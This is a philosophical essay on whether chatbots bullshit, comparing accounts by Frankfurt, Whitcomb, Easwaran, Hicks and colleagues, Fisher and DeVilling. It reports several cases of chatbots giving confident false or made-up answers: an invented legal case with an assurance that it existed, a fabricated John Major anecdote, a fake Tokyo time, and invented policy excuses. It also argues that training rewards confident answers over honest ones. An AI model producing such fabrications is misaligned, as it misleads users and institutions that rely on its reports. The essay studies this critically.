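If bullshitting does not require an assertion, the argument that chatbots don't bullshit because they make no assertions fails, but this does not prove that they do bullshit. Whether bullshitting requires asserting something or only saying it matters only for chatbots that say things without fully asserting them. If saying is enough, Butlin and Viebahn's argument about sanctions does not show that chatbots don't bullshit, but an argument that they have no intentions might.

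### The bull session

The best evidence that bullshitting is a way of asserting is Frankfurt's bull session, in which friends try out opinions that nobody takes them to hold. Suppose one of them says that all marriages should expire after ten years. He isn't asserting this, since the others can't hold him to it the next day, and he may not care whether it is true. Frankfurt nevertheless denies that such talk is bullshit. If bullshitting is a way of asserting, this is easy to explain, because the friends assert nothing, however little they care about the truth.

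Frankfurt, however, says that a bull session isn't bullshit because nobody in it is pretending to care about the truth. A bull session lacks both assertion and pretense, so it can't show which of them bullshit requires. To find out, we need cases in which people pretend to care about the truth without asserting anything.

### Bullshit questions

Questions provide such cases. Whitcomb, in *Bullshit Questions*, describes four people who ask something without caring whether the answer is true:

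- A lawyer whose clients have often lied to him asks a new client whether she is innocent, as he always does.
- A student asks whether Descartes was a skeptic, planning to repeat the answer in an exam, and would not mind finding out that it was wrong.
- A self-absorbed man asks what you do for a living so that he can have the next turn to talk.
- A philosopher asks a question after a lecture in order to look clever.

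It is natural to say that these people are bullshitting, even though none of them asserts anything. Whitcomb argues that their questions share important features with bullshit assertions. The questions are insincere in a way that concerns the truth, since the questioners do not care whether what they hear is true, just as the orator on the Fourth of July does not care whether what he says is true. Asking such questions too often could also weaken people's habit of attending to the facts, which is what Frankfurt feared from bullshit.

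Whitcomb adds an argument from hypocrisy, in which the orator takes questions after his speech and later learns that four of the questioners didn't care about his answers. He feels manipulated, so he tracks them down and berates them. He seems to be a hypocrite, and a good explanation is that he is criticizing them for bullshitting when he had been bullshitting too. Whitcomb concedes that there may be other explanations. One is that the orator and his questioners were all insincere, which would be enough to make him a hypocrite. Similarly, a tax cheat who rails against shoplifters is a hypocrite even though cheating on taxes is a different offense.

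The comparison with assertions is more persuasive. On Frankfurt's stricter account, what distinguishes the bullshitter is that he misrepresents what he is up to. The philosopher at the lecture does this by pretending to want to know the answer. She need not be implicitly asserting that she wants to know, since people can give false impressions of their aims in many ways without asserting anything, such as by nodding along to a story while thinking about something else.

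A question can also be bullshit because of what it implies. If you praise Billy as a philosophy student and somebody responds, after a long pause, "Have you seen how good his penmanship is?", the question implies that Billy is bad at philosophy. Whitcomb notes that the question may be bullshit because the speaker doesn't care whether this is true. A defender of the first premise might treat such a hint as a disguised assertion. That reply doesn't work for the earlier examples of the lawyer and the student, because they are indifferent to the answer, not to something they hint at. Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025) have since developed their own account of bullshit questions, which also draws on the literature about assertions.

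Whitcomb goes too far with one example. If a friend in a bull session asks about the biggest fish you have ever caught, but doesn't care about the answer and doesn't hide it, Whitcomb calls the question "baldfaced bullshit". He compares the friend to a former president who often presents himself as caring about the truth while knowing that his listeners know he doesn't. But the president still presents himself as caring, even if he fools nobody, whereas friends in a bull session need not present themselves as wanting a true answer. We can accept the four main cases and still agree with Frankfurt about bull sessions.

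Questions can be bullshit, so bullshitting doesn't always require an assertion, but this is weaker evidence that a chatbot can bullshit. ELIZA, the program that played a psychotherapist, produced questions such as "who else in your family takes care of you?" without concern for whether the user's answer was true. If ELIZA asked these questions, they were arguably bullshit in Whitcomb's sense. But a philosopher who thinks chatbots assert nothing because they have no intentions will probably say they ask nothing for the same reason.

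### Promises, warnings and searches at the airport

*Bullshit activities* (Easwaran 2023) gives an example of a bullshit promise. Two old roommates run into each other downtown after years without contact, and one says, "Let us meet up in the next few weeks." Both know that neither expects it to happen. This differs from the usual insincere promise because the speaker isn't trying to make his old roommate expect a meeting.

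Easwaran first defines bullshitting for statements. An honest speaker mainly wants her listeners to believe what she says because they trust her honesty, and she believes it herself. A liar wants the same thing but believes that what she says is false. Anyone else who makes a statement is bullshitting, which can happen in two ways. The speaker may not mainly be trying to get people to believe her, like the orator, or she may want them to believe something she has no view on. For example, a political campaigner who cares about health care may tell a voter that her party will make housing cheaper with no idea whether it will.

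To extend this to other speech acts, Easwaran replaces the wish to be believed with whatever intention is characteristic of the act, and belief with whatever attitude makes the act sincere. Someone who promises characteristically intends the listener to expect something, and is sincere if she intends to do it. When an utterance is "put forward as" a certain kind of speech act, it is:

- *earnest* if the speaker has both the characteristic intention and the sincere attitude;
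- *insincere* if she has the characteristic intention and an attitude contrary to the sincere one;
- *bullshit* otherwise.

The roommate's promise is bullshit because it lacks the intention characteristic of promising. People who click "Yes" on a software license they haven't read make a different kind of bullshit promise, since they intend neither to keep the terms nor to break them. For decades California businesses put up signs saying their premises contained chemicals known to cause cancer. If a business did this only to comply with the law, and not to make anyone careful, its warning was bullshit too.

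Easwaran also includes acts that involve no speech. For years American airports made passengers take off their shoes and throw away large bottles of liquid. If the point was to put on a show of security and not to reduce any risk, the search was bullshit. (Similarly, Cova, in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, counts fancy names for dishes among the clearest cases of bullshit, and naming a dish is not asserting anything.)

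Another of Easwaran's cases, which comes from John Searle, casts doubt even on the premise that bullshitting requires saying something. An American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War gruffly recites a line of German poetry he half remembers from school, hoping that his captors know no German and will take him for a German officer. He is trying to bullshit his way out of captivity, but he doesn't assert what the line means. It is doubtful that he even says it in the way an actor would, since a list of German vegetables would have worked just as well.

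A defender of the first premise could reply that Easwaran is describing a different concept. Easwaran admits that the new concept may not match ordinary usage or what Frankfurt meant, and recommends it because it is useful. But Frankfurt did not define bullshit as a kind of assertion. He approached it through humbug, which he said people can accomplish by deeds as well as words. He also warned that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions for bullshit would be somewhat arbitrary. His mention of "making assertions" is therefore weak support for a premise that is supposed to hold without exception.

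The defender might instead narrow the premise to people who bullshit by making statements, and claim that they are asserting something. Questions and airport searches don't refute this claim, but Easwaran's account of statements creates a difficulty for it. On Grice's theory, a speaker asserts something only if he intends his audience to believe it. Frankfurt's orator, the standard example of a bullshitter, doesn't care whether the crowd believes that God guided the Founding Fathers, so on this theory he asserts nothing. A defender who uses Grice's theory to show that chatbots don't assert anything therefore can't also claim that everyone who bullshits by making statements does.

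The argument could still hold if assertion required only the ability to form such intentions, which the orator has. It also holds on Butlin and Viebahn's theory, because the orator can lose credibility and has something to lose by it. So the incompatibility argument works better if chatbots fail to assert because they cannot answer for what they say than if they fail because they do not intend anyone to believe it.

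### How rival definitions are worded

Definitions of bullshit differ in how much they require the bullshitter to do, and some mention speaking but not asserting. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, lists three such alternatives to Frankfurt's definition: speaking without adequate evidence, with indifference toward inquiry, or with too little concern for the audience.

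The most developed of these is Stokke and Fallis's account of indifference toward inquiry. They treat conversation as a cooperative project of sharing true information, which proceeds by answering smaller questions, known as questions under discussion. When Louise tells her customer that it always rains in Chicago, she raises the question of what the weather is like there and tries to settle it with a particular answer, which she believes to be false. Now suppose that the orator tells the crowd how George Washington chopped down a cherry tree, a story that she has researched and believes to be false. She is lying, but she isn't trying to settle any question about Washington. Any story that made her look patriotic would do. On this account the orator is bullshitting because she is indifferent to the inquiry, and Louise is only lying. (Stokke and Fallis's more recent proposal allows that Louise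 is bullshitting as well.)

The account doesn't require an assertion. In Whitcomb's simplified version, a bullshitter tries to get others to accept something as common ground, but doesn't care whether it correctly answers the question under discussion. People can do this by hinting at something, as with Billy's penmanship, or by taking it for granted. If we are discussing whether the queen stole the tarts and someone asks, just to be entertaining, "How come the tarts aren't stolen after all?", he takes it for granted that they aren't, and so tries to add this to the common ground without asserting it.

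The account does require the bullshitter to *try* to do something, which is as demanding as requiring the intentions that chatbots supposedly lack. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, there was a clear question under discussion. ChatGPT answered it, and Schwartz treated the answer as information. Judged by its effect on him, the reply contributed to the conversation. But whether ChatGPT was trying to contribute is as controversial as whether it was asserting anything.

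Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, avoids some of this difficulty by defining bullshitting as carelessness about the evidence for one's conversational contribution, rather than in terms of intentions. A contribution need not be an assertion, and people can be careless without meaning to be. Still, we normally call something careless only if it could have taken care, so we would have to decide whether a chatbot can.

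*Bullshit (general)*, the broadest definition that philosophers have applied to ChatGPT, likewise requires a speaker but no assertion. The wording of these definitions therefore gives little support to the premise that bullshitting is asserting. It gives more support to the premise that bullshitting requires saying something, so anyone who thinks that chatbots say nothing can still use the weaker version of the argument.

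### Chatbot apologies

In *Chatbot apologies*, P. D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz argue that chatbots can at most produce rote apologies, like a bank's recorded message apologizing for the delay. A weighty apology takes responsibility for a wrong and commits the speaker to doing better. They think a chatbot can't do this because it lacks the necessary beliefs, intentions and moral standing. They use an exchange from October 2024, in which a user told Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that a recent wrong answer had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this could be, then asked what the question had been about.

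It is tempting to say that Copilot's apology was bullshit, but Frankfurt's exact sense of the word does not fit. Magnus and colleagues point out that an apology can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate. It would make no sense to criticize someone for not caring whether her apology is true. (Copilot's reply also contained sentences that could be true or false, such as the claim to understand the user's frustration, so Frankfurt's sense might still fit those.)

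Magnus and colleagues consider two ways of broadening the definition. G. A. Cohen's output-based account won't help, because it defines bullshit by faults in the text, and a person could have used Copilot's sentences to apologize sincerely. Easwaran's approach is more promising. People apologize partly to agree on what happened and why it was wrong, so an apology reflects a moral record that can be accurate or inaccurate. Someone who apologizes without caring about this record might be bullshitting. Copilot apologized before it had any information about what it had supposedly done, and chatbots often apologize when a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did this might only want to smooth things over, as the orator only wants to look patriotic.

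Magnus and colleagues do not insist on the broader definition of "bullshit". They suggest we could instead reserve the word for Frankfurt's sense and find a new disparaging term for what is wrong with chatbot apologies. Their main point, that chatbots can't apologize, doesn't depend on which term we use.

They also remark that calling chatbot output bullshit "dovetails" with recognizing that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions. According to the incompatibility argument, the two claims contradict each other. The disagreement arises because the word "bullshit" is doing two jobs:

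- In the incompatibility argument, bullshit is a dishonest use of real assertion. A bullshitter takes part in the practice of asserting and abuses it, as a corrupt official abuses a real office. Something that can't hold the office can't be corrupt in it.
- In the remark about dovetailing, bullshit is something that looks like an assertion but lacks the concern for truth that should lie behind one. It is more like the work of an impostor who never held the office. The fact that chatbots do not really assert is then part of what is wrong with their output.

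Frankfurt's comparison of bullshit with counterfeits better suits the reading that bullshit is an impostor, something that passes for an assertion without being one. A forged banknote isn't a banknote, but forgers are still guilty even though they issue no real money. Easwaran's definition also supports this reading, since it requires only that an utterance be put forward as a statement. A chatbot with no beliefs or intentions could not meet the conditions for honesty or lying, so any statement it put forward would count as bullshit by default.

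This gives a good reason to reject the premise that bullshitting requires a real assertion. But it doesn't explain who puts the statement forward. Forged banknotes have forgers, and impostors intend to pass for what they are not. If a malfunctioning printing press produced something that looked like a banknote, the note would not be a forgery until somebody tried to spend it. Magnus and colleagues make their remark in passing and do not address this problem.

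### Bullshit inside the make-believe

A fictionalist can accept the incompatibility argument and still say that chatbots bullshit within a fiction. Mallory holds that users make believe that chatbots assert things. If so, it might be true within the make-believe that a chatbot bullshits, just as it is true in *Othello* that Iago lies.

In some conversations, the text itself makes it natural to imagine a bullshitter. *Chatbot apologies* describes a November 2024 conversation in which a user asked DuckDuckGo's chatbot, which ran on Meta's model Llama, for links to its sources. The chatbot replied that providing links could violate copyright or look like an endorsement. When the user objected that these excuses made no sense, it said instead that its training data did not include web addresses and that it had instructions not to give direct links. It added that it had no insight into the reasons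 for this policy and should not have made the claims about copyright. The character in this conversation makes up reasons and then admits to doing so.

ChatGPT's reply to Schwartz, by contrast, presents a confident assistant, and nothing in it suggests that the assistant doesn't care about the truth. A user who later learns that *Varghese* does not exist could imagine that the assistant was honestly mistaken or lying. They would have to draw on what they know about language models to imagine that it was bullshitting.

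According to Walton's theory of make-believe, which Mallory adopts, real things can settle what is true in a story even if its author never mentions them. Sherlock Holmes lives on the real Baker Street, so in the stories he lives near Regent's Park. Similarly, a user who thinks that a model merely produces likely text may imagine a character who says whatever sounds right, while a user who knows nothing about models may imagine an honest expert. The two users are playing different games of make-believe with the same text, and the chatbot bullshits only in the first user's game.

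Even when the character does bullshit, it isn't obvious that anything real deserves criticism, since we don't blame an actor for Iago's lies. But people who ask chatbots for facts are not watching a play. Magnus and colleagues compare them to someone whose friend tells her to find Orion's belt and look up from there. The hunter Orion is imaginary, but the directions are about real stars, and she can reasonably complain if the directions are wrong.

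As with Mallory's example of Siri and the film, we can set aside the pretense that ChatGPT speaks and keep what bears on the real world. The remark that it was bullshitting about *Varghese* then means roughly that the program produced those words by a process that did not depend on whether the case existed. That may or may not be true, but it is a real criticism of the output, and it matters to anyone who relies on the program.

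However, this criticism is milder than the original charge. It applies equally to a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, which we call broken. When we accuse a person of bullshitting, we also mean that he should have cared about the truth and didn't. That part of the charge applies only to the character, so it no longer holds once we stop pretending that the character exists.

Knowing that a chatbot is bullshitting isn't enough to decide whether to believe its output. Easwaran imagines a teacher, Mrs. Smith, who convincingly recites her school's lecture notes on evolution but has never wondered whether they are true. She is bullshitting, yet her pupils can learn about evolution from her because the school prepared the notes well. Similarly, users might learn from a chatbot character that bullshits if the system behind it is reliable enough.

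The make-believe could still be useful. Magnus and colleagues argue that there is little point in pretending that a chatbot apologizes, because this only adds to a fantasy about the chatbot and we learn nothing else from it. They allow that it would be different if chatbots apologized more profusely for worse mistakes, since users could then learn how serious a mistake was. By this standard, pretending that a chatbot bullshits is worthwhile if it helps users predict its errors. A lawyer who imagines the chatbot as a student bluffing through an exam is more likely to check its citations than one who imagines it as a careful librarian. But both characters are imaginary, so if anyone is to blame for the false citations, it must be someone outside the make-believe.

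## Soft bullshit: indifference to truth without a mind

Outside the make-believe, the chatbot itself is the obvious candidate for the bullshitter. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter. A soft bullshitter is indifferent to the truth of what it says but doesn't intend to mislead anyone about its aims. They aren't confident that chatbots have intentions, but their argument is meant to hold either way.

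### The argument by cases

They reason roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
2. If it has none, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has intentions, it aims to produce convincing text, so it still does not intend to convey truths.
4. If it does not intend to convey truths, it is indifferent to whether its utterances are true.
5. Therefore, ChatGPT is indifferent to whether its utterances are true, and so it is a soft bullshitter.

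The conclusion is slightly too strong. If ChatGPT has intentions, it might intend to mislead users about its aims, which would make its bullshit hard. The argument shows at most that ChatGPT is either a soft or a hard bullshitter.

The fourth step also needs support. A liar doesn't intend to convey truths, but on Frankfurt's account she isn't indifferent to them. So if ChatGPT has intentions, we need to know what it aims at instead of truth. Hicks and his colleagues answer that engineers designed language models to continue a text in a likely way. Likely continuations are often true, since people are right more often than chance would predict, but a model can produce them without aiming at truth. Good human bullshit often contains some truth too, which helps make it convincing.

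In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) compares a language model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but this helps us find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. Routledge concludes that calling the model indifferent to truth is misleading. But Hicks and his colleagues already accept that a model can be accurate without aiming at accuracy, and a compass doesn't aim at anything. The comparison gives us good reason to trust some outputs, but it doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT intends to convey truths.

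A better objection concerns the later stages of training. In *Output first*, a talk on language models and bullshit, Wyatt reports Gunkel and Coghlan's 2025 point that models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth. Hicks and his colleagues describe training mainly as practice in predicting words. They mention OpenAI's plan to train models in step-by-step reasoning, but doubt that it will completely solve the problem. Engineers now routinely reward models for verifiably correct answers. If predicting words can give a model the aim of sounding convincing, these rewards could presumably give it the aim of being correct. So if chatbots have intentions, whether they are indifferent to truth depends on how engineers trained each one.

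If it has no intentions, the argument is much simpler and doesn't depend on ChatGPT's training. But the argument then seems to apply to everything else without intentions.

### Rocks, books and toys

Hicks, Humphries and Slater raise this objection themselves. A rock can't care about truth either, but it would be absurd to call it a bullshitter, and a book can contain bullshit without being a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT produces text itself and appears to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. They add that most people who have considered the matter think its sentences are typically meaningful. Its designers also made it good at sounding convincing, which isn't true of pens or dictionaries.

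These differences are real, but they may not be enough. The three philosophers' own definition of bullshit requires a speaker who is indifferent to the truth of an utterance, and something can appear to perform speech acts without being a speaker. A Magic 8 Ball, for example, is a toy that answers yes-or-no questions by floating a random reply, such as "It is certain", up to a small window. The reply is a meaningful sentence that looks like an answer, and the toy can't care whether it is true, but the toy isn't bullshitting anyone. ChatGPT composes new sentences and is far more convincing, but it isn't obvious why either ability would make it a speaker.

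The answer to the rock objection can therefore be read in two ways. It may mean that ChatGPT really performs speech acts, which would make it a speaker to which the definition applies. Hicks and his colleagues give no argument for this, and a philosopher who thinks that chatbots say nothing will reject it. Or it may mean that ChatGPT merely looks as if it performs speech acts, which shows only that it looks like a bullshitter. Hicks and his colleagues reply in a footnote that even if Mallory is right and the outputs are literally meaningless, we can still talk about them as expressing propositions. We can, but that returns us to the make-believe, where the bullshitter is an imaginary character.

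The word "utterance" causes a related problem. Routledge objects that an actor rehearsing a script, or someone singing a song, is indifferent to the truth of the words but is hardly bullshitting. If any words a speaker produces count as an utterance, the definition makes both of them soft bullshitters. Wyatt suggests that Hicks and his colleagues presumably mean an assertion when they say "utterance". This would exclude the actor and the singer, but if chatbots make no assertions, it would also exclude ChatGPT.

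They could avoid both results by counting only words that an audience would naturally take for an assertion. People watching a rehearsal don't think the actor is informing them of anything, whereas Schwartz thought ChatGPT was telling him that *Varghese* was a real case. This restriction fits the idea that bullshit passes for an assertion without being one. But there is still no speaker, so we have to ask what it means to call ChatGPT indifferent.

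### Not caring and being unable to care

If ChatGPT has no mind, it is indifferent to truth only in the thin sense, as a rock is. The thick sense requires an attitude of not caring, which something without a mind can't have. The other half of the argument also fails to establish thick indifference, because ChatGPT could intend to produce convincing text and have no attitude to truth at all.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater defend the thin sense by appealing to the harm that bullshit does. Frankfurt warned that civilized life depends on respect for the distinction between true and false. They argue that this respect is endangered both by someone who tries to pass himself off as truthful and by someone who talks for the sake of talking, without considering whether what he says is true. This shared harm is a good reason to worry about idle talkers, and perhaps about chatbots, but a weaker reason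 to put them in the same category as bullshitters, because different things can do the same harm.

Some critics propose a requirement between the thin and thick senses, that only something that could care about truth can be indifferent to it. Similarly, we don't call a stone blind just because it can't see. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature site, argues that calling a language model indifferent to truth is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Gunkel and Coghlan, as Wyatt reports, make a more cautious argument. A human soft bullshitter doesn't care whether some of his assertions are true, but he is capable of caring. Whether language models are capable of it is highly contentious, so comparing them to human bullshitters is questionable.

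This objection relies on one of Hicks, Humphries and Slater's main premises. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they write that ChatGPT and its peers "cannot care", which they treat as the clearest sign that chatbots are indifferent to truth. Their critics conclude from the same premise that chatbots can't be indifferent to truth.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle who is right. People call the sea indifferent to sailors without meaning that it could have cared. But calling someone a bullshitter is an accusation, and part of the complaint is that he could have paid attention to the truth. So the ordinary charge does seem to require an ability to care about the truth, even if "indifferent" has looser uses.

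If chatbots could care about truth, the capacity objection would fail, but the argument from their lack of intentions would probably fail too. We would then have to find out whether a particular chatbot does care. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense and proposes a way to measure their indifference to truth.

Another reply is that engineers can make a chatbot take account of the truth of its sentences, for example by having it look up an answer before giving it. They can't do this with a rock, which produces no sentences. If they could have done it with a chatbot and didn't, the chatbot lacks a sensitivity to truth that it could have had. Sarah Fisher builds her account of bullshitting without a mind around this idea.

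### Fisher's objection and her replacement

Fisher agrees that chatbots behave rather like human bullshitters, and she grants for the sake of argument that thin indifference is enough for bullshit. But in her view the problem remains, because a system without intentions isn't a speaker. Wind in the trees may sound exactly like somebody saying "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but nobody has said anything in either case. If a chatbot also says nothing, it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

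Fisher acknowledges a looser sense of "say", in which what a chatbot says is just the conventional meaning of its sentence. She doesn't think this helps Hicks, Humphries and Slater, because they accuse ChatGPT of bullshitting. Bullshitting is an activity that somebody has to perform, and a sentence's having a conventional meaning doesn't show that anybody is performing it.

She then points out two ways in which chatbots differ from wind and stones. First, their outputs play the same part in a conversation as a person's answers. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France and it produces "The capital of France is Paris", the sentence conveys that information even if nothing intended to convey it. Second, this is no accident, since engineers trained the system on human writing and designed it to respond convincingly. Hicks and his colleagues use much the same facts to argue that ChatGPT fits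 their definition. Fisher uses them to write a new one:

*Mindless bullshitting* is issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing that content for truth or falsity.

A proposition is what a sentence expresses when it describes things as being a certain way. A prompt is fact-seeking when the user wants reliable information, as with a straightforward question about a matter of public record, so a request for a story doesn't count. Schwartz's question about whether *Varghese* was a real case clearly counts. His earlier instruction to argue a legal point is less clear, since lawyers often want the best argument for a side whether or not it is right.

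Fisher defines bullshit by the lack of a verification procedure rather than by an attitude to truth, so her definition doesn't mention speakers, assertion or attitudes. A verification procedure is some way for available information to confirm or refute the content and so constrain what the system produces. A chatbot that only predicts one word after another has no such procedure. By this definition, it bullshits whenever it answers a factual question, even when it correctly names Paris as the capital of France.

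Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, complains that Fisher and other critics don't fully answer Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms. The complaint seems unfair to Fisher's objection about speakers, because the definition she is objecting to requires a speaker. It is fairer to her own proposal, which changes the terms. She acknowledges that her definition necessarily departs from Frankfurt's by leaving out mental states.

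### John Major and the pond

Fisher illustrates the proposal with her own test. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied that it had happened at a garden party or similar event in the summer of 1992. In its account, Major stepped too close to the edge of a pond that plants or uneven ground had probably hidden, and he came out soaked but smiling while photographers took pictures. The reply added that the episode made him more endearing to the public and remained an "enduring moment in British political history".

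In November she entered the same prompt. This time ChatGPT replied that there was no documented incident of this kind and that she might be misremembering. It seemed to Fisher that the program had begun to check its possible outputs, which would have reduced its tendency to bullshit.

She withdraws this suggestion in a footnote, because other users could still get false accounts with the same or similar prompts. Two replies are also weak evidence of a new procedure. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Engineers might also have trained it to be wary of questions about embarrassing incidents, without giving it any way to check whether they happened. The second reply was better than the first, but by Fisher's definition it could also have been bullshit. The example still shows what kind of change she has in mind.

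### How checking would end the bullshitting

Fisher describes several ways to build in a check. A system could compare its draft answer with online material before the user sees it, then remove or flag anything doubtful. It could recognize a factual question and send the user to an authoritative source instead of writing an answer. It could also pass the question to other software. For example, when a user asks for the distance between two cities, ChatGPT can send the question to Wolfram Alpha, which calculates the distance from their coordinates. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches outside sources and uses what it finds in its answer. Fisher thinks a chatbot that really uses such a procedure is no longer bullshitting.

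The answer may still be false. Someone who passes on a wrong departure time from an official timetable has made a mistake, but she hasn't bullshitted. Fisher likewise holds that a chatbot isn't bullshitting if it took some account of whether the content was true. Its sources need not be good, because people who sincerely believe what they say aren't bullshitting, even if they rely on poor evidence.

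Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a chatbot connected to a database still isn't trying to convey the information in it. In their view, the chatbot writes its query as it writes everything else, by estimating what a suitable query would look like, and then uses the result to make its answer more convincing.

They are right that a search can go wrong at either end. But if they require a chatbot to be *trying* to convey information, a mindless system can never avoid bullshitting. Such a system could compare every sentence with a perfect encyclopedia and show users only those that match. It would still have no intentions, so it wouldn't intend to convey truths, and by the argument above it would be a soft bullshitter. That seems wrong, and Fisher's definition gives a better answer because it distinguishes this system from one that produces whatever sounds likely.

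A check covers only the content it assesses. Suppose ChatGPT had looked up *Tseng*, the real decision that the invented *Varghese* opinion misquotes, and confirmed only that it existed. The citation would have passed, but ChatGPT would still have been bullshitting about the quoted passage.

### A careless checker, a liar and a cynic

Suppose a chatbot checks each answer against the first web page it finds, which is often a joke or an advertisement. By Fisher's definition, the chatbot isn't bullshitting, because it takes some account of truth and the definition doesn't require good sources.

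This is less plausible than it first appears. Among people, we distinguish someone who honestly trusts a bad source from someone who glances at a headline so that he can claim to have checked. The second person is very likely bullshitting. The two differ in why they stopped looking, but a mindless system has no reasons of its own for stopping. Fisher's definition therefore treats both cases alike. We could look to the engineers' reasons instead, but then the bullshitting would be partly theirs.

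There must also be some minimum standard for what counts as assessing. A program that generated the question "Is this true?" after each sentence and always answered yes would not be assessing anything. Fisher can exclude this program by her test, because information that would confirm or refute the content does not constrain its output. If ChatGPT produced its assurance to Schwartz that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" in the same way as it produced the case itself, the assurance was no better than that automatic yes.

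Fisher also imagines a model that assesses its outputs and releases only those it finds false. She thinks this would be something like lying, but not bullshitting. This follows Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters. The example also shows that mindless bullshitting is a narrow fault, because a system can be free of it and still be worse than useless to anyone who wants to know the facts.

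A harder case is a third imaginary model that assesses every answer accurately, then ignores the result and releases whatever users will like best. By the wording of Fisher's definition, it isn't bullshitting, because it has assessed the content. But it closely resembles the cynical advertiser who, as Frankfurt conceded, is both lying and bullshitting. The definition should therefore require that the assessment affect what the system produces. Fisher's remarks about constraint suggest she would accept this change.

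Her definition is also unclear about when the assessment has to happen. People don't consult an atlas before naming the capital of France, because they learned it long ago, perhaps from a teacher who corrected their mistakes. If engineers have corrected a model in a similar way during training, it may seem unfair to say it is bullshitting just because it doesn't check again when a user asks.

### What training rewards

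In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) looks for the indifference in training rather than in the moment of answering. DeVilling argues that the people who grade a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback tend to prefer full, fluent and confident answers to "I don't know", so the chatbot learns to sound as if it knows.

In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks a commercial chatbot for the current time in Tokyo, and it answers 3:47 p.m. When the user points out that it has no access to real-time data, it apologizes for giving a specific time. On DeVilling's account, nothing has malfunctioned, because training rewards answers like the first one.

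DeVilling calls this "bullshit without bullshitter". On this proposal, a communicative act is bullshit when the prospect of impressing an audience, rather than the evidence, determines its assertoric force. No mind has to be indifferent to truth, because the indifference lies in a reward that does not depend on truth.

This removes the need for a bullshitter but still requires an assertion. DeVilling denies that language models have beliefs or intentional states but still describes them as asserting things, because their outputs function as claims to knowledge. Philosophers who hold the no-assertion view, on which a chatbot's outputs have no assertoric force, would deny that functioning this way is enough to make an output an assertion.

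However, DeVilling's argument can do without real assertoric force. The paper proposes a ratio for judging whether a model sounds more confident than it should:

Φ = expected confidence ÷ expected support from evidence

A value near 1 means that the confidence matches the evidence, and a much higher value means that the model is overreaching. DeVilling would measure confidence by the presence or absence of phrases such as "I'm not certain". These are features of the wording, and text can have them whether or not anyone asserts it. So we could say that chatbot text is bullshit when the prospect of impressing users, and not the evidence, determines how confident it sounds. (DeVilling offers the ratio as a guide to what training should aim at and admits that measuring support from evidence is still an open problem.)

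This version deals well with a model that estimates how reliable its answers are but doesn't use the estimate. DeVilling imagines a similar model that has only 60% confidence about when the steam engine was invented but outputs, without qualification, that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical one in 1712. The model's estimate may be excellent, but it doesn't affect what the user reads.

DeVilling goes too far in claiming that none of the preferences used in training encode truth. Raters sometimes notice mistakes and mark them down, and engineers can reward answers that match a known solution. The examples about Tokyo and the parcel deliveries illustrate the argument, but they can't show how much truth counts in the training of any particular model. If the reward depends partly on accuracy, DeVilling's account implies that the output is bullshit only to some degree. DeVilling's remedy,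 rewarding well-supported confidence and honest admissions of ignorance, assumes that training can change that degree.

Fisher and DeVilling can disagree about the same chatbot. Suppose that engineers reward a chatbot only for pleasing users, then add a program that blocks every answer it can't confirm. By Fisher's definition, the whole system isn't bullshitting. DeVilling holds that a system is bullshitting if its reward is indifferent to truth, so the chatbot within the whole system is still bullshitting. Now suppose that engineers reward another chatbot only for correct answers and for admitting ignorance, but it checks nothing when a user asks a question. By DeVilling's account, this chatbot isn't bullshitting. The same is true by Fisher's definition only if assessment during training counts.

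Her definition would be more plausible if training did count. A person who learned her facts carefully isn't bullshitting when she answers from memory, and it would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter standard. But training can cover only some of the questions users ask. A chatbot that learned the capital of France from corrected answers might still invent a legal case, just as a well-taught student might bluff when an exam goes beyond the syllabus.

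### An old word for a new concept

Hicks, Humphries and Slater's definition of soft bullshit could be compatible with a modest version of the no-assertion view, on which chatbots say things without asserting them, as actors do. Chatbots would then be speakers who produce utterances, so the definition can apply to them, though Hicks, Humphries and Slater would still have to explain why actors aren't soft bullshitters. But if chatbots say nothing at all, they aren't speakers and can't produce soft bullshit under this definition. That leaves something like mindless bullshitting, or DeVilling's bullshit without a bullshitter.

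Fisher leaves open how her concept relates to the old one. Human and mindless bullshitting might be two kinds of the same thing, or the word might be only a metaphor when we apply it to machines. Her definition might also cover people, in which case nobody's mental states would matter to whether they are bullshitting. She suggests choosing whichever option explains more. Treating people and machines together makes sense if bullshit is dangerous only because it puts content into circulation without regard for truth, but not if the danger lies in the minds and characters of bullshitters.

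Frankfurt's reasons for objecting to bullshit only partly apply to a chatbot without a mind. He worried that bullshitting harms people by making them lose the habit of attending to the facts, but such a chatbot has no habit to lose. He also feared for institutions that depend on telling true from false, and a court that receives six invented decisions has this problem whether or not a mind produced them. The new concept keeps only his concern for listeners.

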